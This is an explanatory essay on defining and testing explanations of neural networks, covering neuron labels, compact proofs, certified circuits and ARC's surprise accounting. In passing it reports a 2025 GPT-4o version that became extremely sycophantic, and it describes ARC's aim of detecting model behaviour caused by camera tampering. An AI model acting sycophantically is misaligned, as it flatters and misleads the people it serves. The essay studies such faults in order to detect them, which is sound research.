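It is usually easy to test a neuron on more inputs. If the labels "days of the week" and "words about schedules" have the same score, we can write sentences that contain "timetable" or "deadline" but no day, and see whether the neuron is active. If two labels agree on every possible input, they make the same claim about when the neuron is active, and it doesn't matter which one we use.

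### Settling for prediction or control

Another response is to give up on uniqueness and ask only whether an explanation is useful. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. In the XOR example, an engineer who wants the network to answer "true" on (1, 1) could succeed either by following the first algorithm and switching off $h_3$ and $h_4$ or by following the second and switching off only $h_3$.

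The drawback is that we can no longer say which algorithm the network uses. Explanations that agree on the tested inputs may also disagree elsewhere, which matters to anyone relying on them for safety. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one. Under this policy, a pipeline would publish both of the neuron's labels and describe the kind of text on which they performed equally well. A user could rely on either label for similar text, but should not assume that either describes the neuron's role in the network.

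### Asking for several kinds of evidence

Méloux and colleagues also point to a framework by Vilas and colleagues (2024), modelled on cognitive neuroscience, under which researchers should test an explanation at several levels and by several criteria. An explanation that passes very different tests is less likely to have succeeded because of a flaw in one of them.

This takes much more work, and the tests have to measure different things. Simulation and detection scores both measure how well a label predicts activity, so passing both adds less evidence than it seems to. For the neuron with two labels, a better combination would be new text from another source, an intervention on the output, and a check for a similar neuron in a model trained from a different random start. These tests might favor one label, but they might not, since the two XOR algorithms would still fit equally well after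 any number of interchange interventions.

### Arguing that the ideal explanation is unique

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the tests are too weak and that only one explanation is right. But in the appendix on their no-miracles argument, they add without further support that ideal explanations are unique.

The XOR example creates a dilemma for this claim. If the ideal explanation includes every neuron's computation, it is unique, but only because the network performs one computation, and it need not be any simpler than the network. If the ideal explanation is a simplification, the four-neuron network appears to have two such explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard excludes many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted, because it requires an explanation to match the activations at every layer, and a small circuit leaves out many neurons. But an explanation that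 must include every activation is again a full description of the network.

Elsewhere in the same paper, they say that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts and goals. This is consistent with uniqueness if the network has one ideal explanation and people describe it in different ways for different purposes. But then people would be reading those descriptions, not the ideal explanation itself.

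*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open the idea of a single true algorithm, but points out that anyone who wants to find it needs evidence that singles it out. Without such evidence, believing that only one algorithm is true makes the neuron's two labels harder to use. If they make different claims about its role, at most one can be right, and we can't tell which from their equal scores.

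## Measuring an explanation by proof length or by remaining surprise

Testing whether a network follows an algorithm takes a lot of human judgement. Someone has to propose the algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and decide how freely to translate the activations. Some researchers would prefer a definition of "explanation" that a computer can apply by itself to give each candidate explanation a numerical score.

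### Explanation as a search problem

In 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, argued that a formal definition of an explanation would turn explaining networks into a search problem. With a definition and a program that checks whether a candidate meets it, a computer can score candidates and look for better ones using gradient descent, the usual way of training networks by many small adjustments. The search might still be hard, but researchers would know what they were looking for and whether they had found it. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* contrasts this kind of goal with older ones for the field, such as "complete reverse-engineering of neural networks".

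ARC's plan had three steps:

1. Define "explanation" formally.
2. Find explanations of a model's important behaviours that are specific enough to tell different causes apart.
3. Check whether the model's behaviour on a particular occasion happens because of a given explanation.

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what a camera will show. It may predict a human face by predicting either that a person will stand in front of the camera or that someone will tamper with it. An explanation of the model's ordinary predictions should involve the person, so a prediction that depends on tampering would stand out in step 3.

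He argues that the search might be feasible. If an explanation has no more parameters than the model, finding it by random search should take no longer than finding the model that way, and something similar may hold for gradient descent. His counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. It takes only about 200 bits to describe, but a regularity in it may depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. He answers that such a pattern matters only if it keeps appearing, so a search with as much computing power as the simulation should find it too. He considered the general claim plausible but had no proof.

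A computer can also calculate the simulation score of a neuron label. But that score depends on how a language model interprets the label, and it measures only how well the label predicts when the neuron is active. Christiano wanted explanations of what the whole model does.

### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Proofs are the strictest explanations that a computer can check. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging an explanation of a network by how short a proof it allows and how much that proof guarantees.

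The researchers trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. They all work in much the same way. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives a number smaller by 1, then copies whatever it attends to.

To turn this account into proofs, the team wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. For each program $C$, they proved in advance that

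$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M) \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of this type}.$$

The proof for one network consists of that general argument and a record of the program running on the network's weights. The record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so the team measured length by counting arithmetic operations.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
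| Cubic | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Trivial | 0 | 0% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and requires no understanding of how the network works. The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values (64 here), relies on the fact that the order of the numbers in an input has almost no effect on the network. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. A general argument then shows that if the network gets the relevant simple inputs right, it also gets the more complicated ones right. This proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy.

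The sub-cubic proofs use the whole account of the mechanism. They are shorter by another factor of 16, but the guarantee drops to at most 70% because they assume the worst case separately for some parts of the calculation instead of checking every combination of three numbers. Some also treat attention as depending only on a number's size, which is only approximately true. Proofs of this kind generally gave better guarantees for networks that fit the simplification more closely, even when the proofs were the same length.

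A wrong explanation can make such a guarantee weak but never false. That is a clear advantage over the simulation score, which can be perfect for a label that is half wrong. *Evaluating Explanations* also credits the method with rewarding accuracy and simplicity directly, and with working for causal explanations however someone found them.

A weak guarantee doesn't always mean a bad explanation, though. A better way of adding two error terms raised one guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of computation, without changing what the team understood about the network. Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

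Gross and colleagues had the most difficulty with small errors. In their single-layer network, four tables of weights jointly determine the attention pattern. When the team simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up.

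### Circuits with a guarantee

Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) sets a stricter requirement for image classifiers, which is that the circuit's output must stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's output for every image in a small region around each chosen image.

To check this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the network, give both the same input, and use existing verification software to prove a limit on how far the two outputs can differ. They remove one part at a time for as long as the guarantee holds. The parts are neurons in the handwritten-digit task and, in the other tasks, filters, each of which detects one pattern across an image.

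| Images | Parts in sampled circuit | Parts in certified circuit | Sampled circuits that pass verification | Time to find certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

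The sampled circuits took less than a second to find, but most failed on images slightly different from those in the sample. The certified circuits needed few extra parts. Hadad and colleagues can also guarantee that a circuit keeps working when the rest of the network takes any values it could produce over a region of inputs. Circuits found by the usual methods, which set the rest of the network to zero or to its average, passed that test 33% to 63% of the time.

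However, certification doesn't make an explanation unique. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, two different circuits match the network on every input, and neither contains an unnecessary part.

Verification software can handle some networks with around a million parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. The guarantees in these experiments cover only images close to the chosen ones. They show that a circuit is enough to reproduce the output, but not what the circuit computes.

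### Why ARC considers proof too strict

ARC helped fund the work on compact proofs, but its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour being explained. The compact proofs, for example, have to allow for worst-case errors.

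It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. In 2024, mathematicians considered it out of reach to prove that a tenth of π's decimal digits are zeros. But anyone who assumes the digits have no pattern will immediately guess one tenth.

ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. The guess changes if someone later points out more.

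Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. In one image model, they explain a neuron that detects curves partly by its connection to an earlier, cruder curve detector. To prove that the later neuron will respond to curves, they would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. In practice, they assume this unless someone finds such a neuron.

Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic estimate can overstate a network's accuracy. ARC hopes to make its estimates reliable by searching thoroughly for structure. For the network that finds the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

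### Counting bits of surprise

Heuristic explanations also need a measure of quality. ARC's proposal, surprise accounting, asks how surprising the behaviour still is once we have the explanation. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit and a one-in-1,024 event carries ten. The score is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation},$$

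and lower is better. The surprise of the explanation counts how often something in it "just worked out" when it could have been otherwise. This stops people from explaining a behaviour with a long list of coincidences. Statisticians use a similar sum, the Bayesian information criterion, to choose between models.

ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves process the same inputs through AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The wiring looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, and we want to explain why.

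| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

If we have noticed nothing, each output could as easily be FALSE, so 256 TRUEs are as surprising as 256 heads in a row.

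Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs. Each TRUE now carries only $\log_2(1/0.75)$ bits, or about 0.415, so 256 of them carry 106.25 bits.

Next, we compare the NOT gates in the two halves. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer exactly one of each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both have one or neither does. This holds for all 15 pairs, so it costs 15 bits. It means that the two halves tend to disagree. Their correlation is −1 at the start and, if we assume that the AND and OR gates are random, it halves with each layer until it reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both halves are FALSE is then

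$$0.25 \times (1 - 0.125) = 0.21875,$$

so the chance of TRUE rises to 0.78125.

In the last pattern, the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. This holds for seven pairs of gates and adds seven bits to the explanation. Since "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)", the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

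A better explanation is unlikely, because ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, making the bottom half its negation and joining the two with an OR gate. The 23 bits correspond exactly to the choices this construction had to fix. More generally, ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise does not exceed the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour.

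The pattern of NOT gates saves only 0.08 bits by itself, although the final explanation depends on it. A search that evaluated each discovery separately could easily discard the pattern. It could also discard an accurate neuron label that becomes useful only after someone explains the surrounding neurons.

Surprise accounting can also tell us when a lookup table is a good enough explanation. Suppose a network has memorised which of 1,000 people won a coin toss. A table of the results takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise. No rule does better, so the table is good enough. If the network instead identifies which numbers from 1 to 1,000 are even, a table still takes 1,000 bits, but a short account of how the network checks the last digit would take far fewer. A printout of the network doesn't reduce the total in either case. In ARC's example, we can see the entire circuit from the start and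 still have 256 bits of surprise.

### Three small trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies these ideas to tiny trained networks. By then, ARC had narrowed its definition of an explanation to a mechanistic estimate of how well a model performs. "Mechanistic" means that the estimate is derived from the model's structure, not from a sample of its outputs.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that has $2^n$ possible inputs. Suppose the network's known structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs we try. Someone who reasons from samples will conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator adjusts only for the 100 observed outputs and puts the average at $100/2^n$, until someone supplies a structural reason for a higher estimate.

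The smallest network that ARC analysed has ten parameters. It receives two numbers and picks the position of the smaller one, with about one error in 13,000. ARC explained its accuracy by dividing the possible inputs into regions and comparing two coefficients in each. The explanation costs about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four of them is larger or smaller than 1 in size
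- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four regions
- about 22 bits for two regions where the coefficients have to be equal, and are equal to within one part in 2,048

Almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply about 40 bits of selection, so it is fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood. It says it "more-or-less" understands a network with 32 parameters.

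ARC studied a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Some of its 16 neurons have very precise descriptions. For example, neuron 2 approximately holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest one, or zero if all of those numbers are negative. ARC derived this from the weights and used similar descriptions to design by hand a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate. But it could not analyze most of the trained network's other neurons this way because their connections are dense. ARC also could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well, so the explanation is incomplete by ARC's own definition.

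### What a text label would cost and save

These neuron descriptions are far more exact than "days of the week", so ordinary labels are unlikely to meet ARC's standard. Ordinary labels do better at explaining only when a neuron is active.

Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 tokens in a text of one million. If we know only how often it is active, its pattern of activity carries about 11,400 bits of surprise. Suppose also that its label has a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, the averages that Huang and colleagues found for OpenAI's high-scoring labels. Knowing which tokens fit the label reduces the surprise to about 6,900 bits. A label of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 62 bits to write down, so even this rather inaccurate label reduces the total by more than 4,400 bits after its own length is counted.

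This calculation leaves out the bits needed to specify which tokens count as days of the week. If a language model with eight billion 16-bit parameters has to decide, the model takes up 128 billion bits. Divided equally among OpenAI's 307,200 labels, that adds about 417,000 bits to each, and a label like this one would need about 93 million tokens of text to save as many bits as it uses. We could reasonably leave out the model's bits, since people already know what the days of the week are, but whether we count them affects the total far more than the wording of the label.

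Either way, the label reduces only the surprise in the neuron's activity. ARC wants to explain the model's performance, and the label doesn't help with that until someone shows how later layers use the neuron.

ARC would also object to how people find labels. A labelling pipeline bases a label on some of the inputs that activate a neuron, on the assumption that others will follow the same pattern. In a 2026 overview of ARC's work, ARC researcher Michael Winer gives an informal rule that mechanistic estimates should never rely on unseen behaviour resembling observed behaviour. He applies this to individual neurons as well as whole models. Under this rule, testing a label on more sentences could never be enough, because the support has to come from the weights.

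### What the bits depend on

Calling the bottom half of the logic circuit "the negation of the top half" takes only a few words, but ARC still counts it as 22 bits, one for each pair of gates or gate inputs that had to match. The score therefore depends less on wording than a word count would.

Remaining surprise still depends on what we would have expected without the explanation. Noticing the final OR gate takes one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely. If only one gate in 16 were an OR, it would take four bits. We know the right probabilities for a logic circuit that someone built with random choices, but not for a trained network, where it is less obvious why a parameter should be equally likely to be larger or smaller than 1. It is also difficult to measure how many bits of selection training supplies, so ARC can say only that its 40 bits "plausibly" match them.

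In October 2024 ARC itself called surprise accounting "an informal framework with many missing details". It listed cherry-picking as an open problem, where the way someone searches for an explanation systematically biases the estimate.

The score also doesn't depend on whether people can understand the explanation. ARC expects that a full explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible. A program would use it to estimate, for example, how often the model will do something catastrophic. ARC accepts that its approach may not be "interpretability" at all. A neuron label is useful mainly because people can read it, so someone who wants to understand a model may reasonably prefer an inaccurate label to a complete explanation that no one can follow.

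### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC began to focus on a test that is easier to apply than counting bits. It compares the error of a mechanistic estimate with the error of simply running the model on random inputs for the same amount of time. ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that with the right explanation a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2 \, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big].$$

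Here $M_\theta$ is a model with weights $\theta$, and $\pi$ is the explanation, which may be at most a constant factor longer than the weights. The estimator $G$ takes both as input and predicts the model's average output over random inputs $x$. The right-hand side is the error we would expect from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs, and $G$ gets about as much time as those runs would take.

The remaining variable, $c$, closes a loophole in ARC's first version, where the explanation could just contain the average output and $G$ could return it. Now $c$ is a random part of the input, and the same explanation has to work for typical values of $c$. There are too many answers for the explanation to list them all in advance.

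A good explanation should do much better than sampling when the model has a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Anyone who knows this can multiply the probabilities and get $10^{-18}$. Sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs to find a single case.

*Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton of ARC, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The definition must also require $G$ to be mechanistic, because random sampling satisfies the inequality too. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The formalisation therefore still relies on informal judgement to distinguish explaining a model from merely measuring it.

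The strongest results so far are for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks that receive random inputs. Their method starts with the statistics of the inputs (averages, correlations and more complicated relations) and calculates how each layer changes them, without running any inputs through the network.

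For networks of width $n$ and fixed depth, they prove that the method can reach an error of about $\varepsilon$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The theorem requires polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. In experiments on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and the more common ReLU activation function, the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

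Random networks have learned nothing, so here the explanation $\pi$ can be empty. For trained networks, the estimator needs information about what training added. ARC's current guess is that this information should be a kind of compression, but Winer writes that ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". In 2025 ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks with only one trained layer. The results of Wu and colleagues therefore show that estimates without sampling can work well, but do not yet show how to explain anything a network has learned.

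### Whether anyone could find such explanations

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 doubts that the search would focus on the right things. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and nothing inside the model explains this further. A model may also encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity connects them. If the score rewards finding the connection, the search could use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory before it explains anything dangerous. But if we accept too many facts without explanation, we might also accept "the model behaves well when tested" without explanation.

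ARC's more recent answer separates the model from its data. ARC aims to explain everything that follows from the model's own computation and to accept only facts about the outside world as brute facts, preferring the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" qualifies because it is a simple fact about text, but "the model always behaves well" should not, because it is about as complicated as the model itself. This rule is clearer, but ARC has put off testing it until it can explain networks that don't depend on real-world data.

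One commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) liked ARC's ideas but doubted they would become the foundation of a "universal theory of interpretability". The commenter wanted ARC to test and improve the assumptions interpretability researchers already make. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda it had read.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, says he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He puts the chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

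Step 3 of the 2022 plan, checking whether a behaviour happened for the reasons a given explanation describes, has made the least progress. According to Winer, nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

There may also be a limit to what anyone can learn from a trained network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled this thoroughly, analysing them would not reveal how the network works, even with a perfect definition of an explanation. ARC's approach to this problem is to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms.

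## Whether analysis of a finished network counts as research

Nearly everyone who labels neurons starts with the finished weights. Critics say such work is description rather than research, and the field's history partly supports them. ARC wants to follow a network through training because too much may be hard to see in the finished weights.

### The case against

Sceptics in AI safety have long complained that interpretability researchers tell just-so stories, explanations that fit everything people have already seen but for which nobody says what observation would count against them. At least some of these sceptics accept that the work has since become more rigorous.

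*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* argues that researchers are working in the wrong order and should explicitly define an explanation, and settle which properties it must have, before they build more methods. It also notes that post-hoc tools have had little impact on the developers, experts and decision-makers who were supposed to use them.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* questions whether taking networks apart is the right approach. Its argument is that scientists who study large, complex systems tend to look for collective behaviour and statistical patterns instead of analysing the smallest parts. This is a good argument against choosing single neurons as the unit of analysis, but a weaker one against studying finished networks, since looking for statistical patterns in a trained network also means studying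 a finished one.

The most damaging evidence is that popular methods have often turned out not to work. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes the case of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Many of these methods produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced all the network's weights with random ones. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, and they looked right to people because people also notice edges. But seeing the maps gave people little or no help in predicting a network's answers. Some of the researchers who exposed these faults designed better versions, and others then found serious faults in those.

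Engineers who build models can be fairly careless about theory because they can soon find out from a benchmark whether an idea works. Researchers have no such score for whether they have understood a network. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how far wrong an analysis can go without one by applying the standard tools of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, an old microprocessor whose design is fully known. Removing certain transistors stopped the game Donkey Kong but not other games, so a researcher might well have labelled them "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors actually performed simple operations, such as addition, that weren't specific to any game. The label would have passed a causal test, so even interventions don't guarantee a good explanation.

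Researchers can create similar test cases by building networks whose workings they know. However, a network forced to learn a chosen algorithm may not resemble ordinary networks, and researchers can't be sure which algorithm a network learned if they train it in the ordinary way.

### Potts's reply

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who worked on the audit of OpenAI's neuron labels, answers the complaint in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that the best interpretability techniques also help to improve models, and that anyone who says this improvement falls outside interpretability has defined the field too narrowly.

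He gives several examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for analysing image classifiers to find one that beat the state of the art. The discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, led to better state-space models, an alternative to transformers. Researchers studied how transformers represent the position of each word and found better ways to encode it, which helped later models handle very long texts.

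These examples show that analysing a finished network can lead to a better one. They give less support to neuron labelling, because none of them depends on a text label for a neuron. Potts also counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability. This makes his claim easier to defend but less informative, since almost any engineer who improves a model has first looked at what it does.

Potts applies a stricter standard to safety. In 2025 a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. Potts says he still has no safety success story for interpretability because, as far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find or fix the fault. But if free-form analysis counts when it improves a model's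 design, it should count here too.

Potts's argument also accepts that research has to lead to better models, a stricter requirement than we place on most sciences. Elsewhere he offers a better defence, comparing AI researchers who work without theory to epidemiologists who work without genetics, but it only covers analysis that contributes to a theory.

### Timing, reused data and untestable stories

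The complaint that the work is post-hoc combines an objection to its timing with two objections to its methods.

The timing is harmless. Geologists study rocks that formed long before they arrived, and nobody calls geology mere analysis for that reason.

A geologist can expect next year's granite to be much like this year's. But as Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, AI researchers produce the things they study, so each new generation of models gives them something new to explain. A true statement about one neuron in GPT-2 XL may therefore interest nobody once the model is obsolete. Induction heads matter more because they appear in many language models.

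Researchers can legitimately look at data without a hypothesis, but they are at fault if they use the same data to suggest a hypothesis and to support it. Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, distinguishes confirmatory research, which tests a prediction made in advance, from exploratory research, which looks for regularities worth testing. Most deep learning research is exploratory. Suggesting a neuron label is too, as long as nobody reports the label as a confirmed finding.

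Researchers can also commit to a standard before they see the result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, set numerical thresholds for its claims before the analysis. A claim that missed its threshold counted as failed, and the researchers could not quietly replace it with a weaker one. The paper credits this rule with three of its most useful results. One was that attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how much each part of a network matters, gave estimates near the end of training that were negatively correlated with the effects the researchers measured directly. A threshold fixed in advance can still be too easy to meet, and it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

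An explanation that no result could refute fails in any field, whether the network is finished or still training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability so that it excludes such explanations. That seems a little too convenient, since it would let researchers disown the field's worst work. When neuroscientists discovered inflated false-positive rates and samples that were too small in brain imaging, they treated the faulty studies as bad research and improved their methods, rather than saying that brain imaging had never been part of their science.

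### From a label to a fresh test

The best-known single neuron in a language model illustrates what a proper test of a neuron label involves. Researchers found it in 2017 in a network trained only to predict text, and labeled it "sentiment" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn a vague claim about neurons into a strong hypothesis in four steps. Their example is about neurons in general but is easy to adapt to sentiment.

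| Hypothesis | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Sentiment neurons are the foundation of how the network works | Nothing, because "foundation" is too vague |
| Weak | If sentiment matters to the network, some neuron should respond to it | Finding no such neuron |
| Average | The network needs its sentiment neuron to judge sentiment as well as it does | Switching the neuron off without losing accuracy |
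| Strong | Switching off sentiment neurons lowers accuracy on emotional texts in proportion to how selective each neuron is | No such pattern, or a larger loss from removing a sentiment direction spread across many neurons |

A high simulation score supports only the weak hypothesis. It shows that a neuron responds to something, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that showing a phenomenon exists rarely explains much. Without a baseline, we don't know how many such neurons to expect by chance.

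Donnelly and Roegiest tested a typical hypothesis in 2019 by switching off the sentiment neuron. The neuron's label had led to the prediction that this would impair the network's ability to detect sentiment, but the impact was minimal. The neuron may still track sentiment well, but the network can evidently judge sentiment without it. Nobody could have learned this by reading the label or looking at more examples of positive and negative text, so it is a research result about a finished network, even though it is negative.

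The result has limits. Removing a neuron may change little even if the network normally uses it, because other neurons may carry the same information. Researchers studying other networks have also reached different conclusions. One team found that neurons selective for particular linguistic features mattered more to performance than less selective ones.

We also can't learn whether a network had to develop a neuron by switching it off. To answer a question like this, Leavitt and Morcos trained new image classifiers with a penalty on neurons that respond much more strongly to some classes than to others. The classifiers did not need such neurons, and having fewer of them sometimes improved performance. In a follow-up, reducing this selectivity also made the classifiers more robust to naturally corrupted images.

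The strongest part of the complaint about finished networks is that some questions, particularly about why training produces certain neurons, require training more networks. This limits what analysis of a finished network can answer, but the analysis is still research, just as astronomy is research even though nobody can rerun the formation of a galaxy.

By this standard, the audit by Huang and colleagues is clearly research, since they made claims that could fail, and many did. Most of the 300,000 labels OpenAI published are closer to a dataset, because nobody has tested them individually beyond the score that came with them. OpenAI's finding that scores fall in deeper layers and larger models is different, because other researchers can check whether it holds elsewhere.

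### Working without a definition

Sciences, including artificial intelligence, have often worked for decades without settling their central definitions. Researchers could accept the points above and still object that nobody should test explanations before defining them, but this history counts against that objection.

John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College the next summer. As Nguyen notes, they were trying to raise money and did not try to define intelligence. They only conjectured that people could describe every feature of it precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. More than fifty years later, Legg and Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Nguyen thinks a universal definition may be unrealistic and suggests instead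 a list of commonly accepted features, such as learning, planning and reasoning.

The researchers at Dartmouth could not have started their work if they had waited for an agreed definition of intelligence, because there still isn't one. But working without a definition had drawbacks. Each research programme judged its own progress, and people kept changing what counted as intelligence as machines succeeded at tasks that had once seemed to require it.

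AI researchers could also test their systems without a definition of intelligence, for example by checking whether a chess program won or an image classifier named the right animal. Neuron labels have no test that is as independent of a definition. Their scores depend on what a label is taken to mean and which inputs count, and a definition of an explanation would settle both. The history of AI is therefore a good reason to keep studying networks before anyone has defined an explanation, but not a reason to trust simulation scores in the meantime.

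Theory sometimes comes before the experimental findings it helps explain. Mathematicians developed much of the theory of Lie groups, which describe continuous symmetries, for reasons that had little to do with physics. Physicists later used it to describe elementary particles. It was so useful partly because mathematicians had developed it much further than any one physical problem required. ARC is making a similar bet by trying to define explanations before it can explain a large model. This may fail because trained networks may not suit mathematical description as well as nature does. Careful mathematics is also slow, and companies replace their models every few months.

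### Which kind of rigor is missing

People who call neuron labelling unrigorous may have different faults in mind. Nguyen divides rigor in AI into three kinds. Conceptual rigor means using clear terms and assumptions, epistemic rigor means establishing reliable knowledge, and operational rigor means building systems that perform reliably in practice.

Labelling pipelines look strongest on operational rigor because they run automatically on hundreds of thousands of neurons and score every label. But Nguyen says a benchmark is only useful if success on it predicts success elsewhere, and for neuron labels it often doesn't. When Huang and colleagues used high-scoring labels to choose which neurons to edit, their choices mostly did no better than chance.

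The rigor of interpretability methods is also uneven. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict a model's behaviour. None meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two. Explanations based on attention patterns fail all three. Probes are reproducible but get a "maybe" on the other two.

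Researchers can fix many of these faults one study at a time, by using fresh data, random baselines and several kinds of text. A single team would find it much harder to fix a lack of conceptual rigor. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field should work with philosophers to clarify its concepts and assumptions. The need is also practical, since in one recent case two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare.

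*Position* (2026), on causal claims in mechanistic interpretability, proposes a modest remedy that doesn't require an agreed definition. Researchers who make a causal claim should say so in the abstract, list the assumptions it depends on, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the main assumptions were false. The paper criticizes researchers for instead reporting a high score for something like faithfulness. Its slogan, "validation is not identification", means that a good score supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions, which can't be determined from the score.

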